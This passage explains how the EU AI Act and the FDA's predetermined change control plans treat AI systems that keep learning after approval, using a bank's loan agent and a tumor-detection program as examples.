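Product law usually assumes that the product on sale is the same one that passed testing. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some allowance for systems that keep learning. Its strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess a person's creditworthiness, unless they are used to detect financial fraud. The bank's loan agent would probably be covered, but an agent that only replaces lost cards probably would not.

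If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires its developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A loan agent that learns only from the loans it approved could create such a loop.

Under Article 43, a substantial modification to a system triggers a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. For credit assessment, the provider normally carries out the procedure itself, so no outside body has to approve the planned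 changes.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and, according to the law firm Cooley, entered into force on July 27, 2026. Under the new dates given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the main high-risk obligations, including Article 15, will apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028, to systems built into products that other EU laws regulate.

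The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing a device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. Under FDA guidance for AI devices, finalized in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that detects tumors could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release an update only if it misses no more tumors than before.

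Both systems work best for changes that a developer can describe and test in advance. A tumor detector has one task and a clear measure of success, but the bank's loan agent might save a new lesson after any conversation, and nobody can list those lessons beforehand. The bank could instead specify which kinds of lesson the agent may save, which tests each lesson must pass and which decisions no lesson may affect. Regulators would then have to decide whether these limits define the changes precisely enough for them to count as predetermined.
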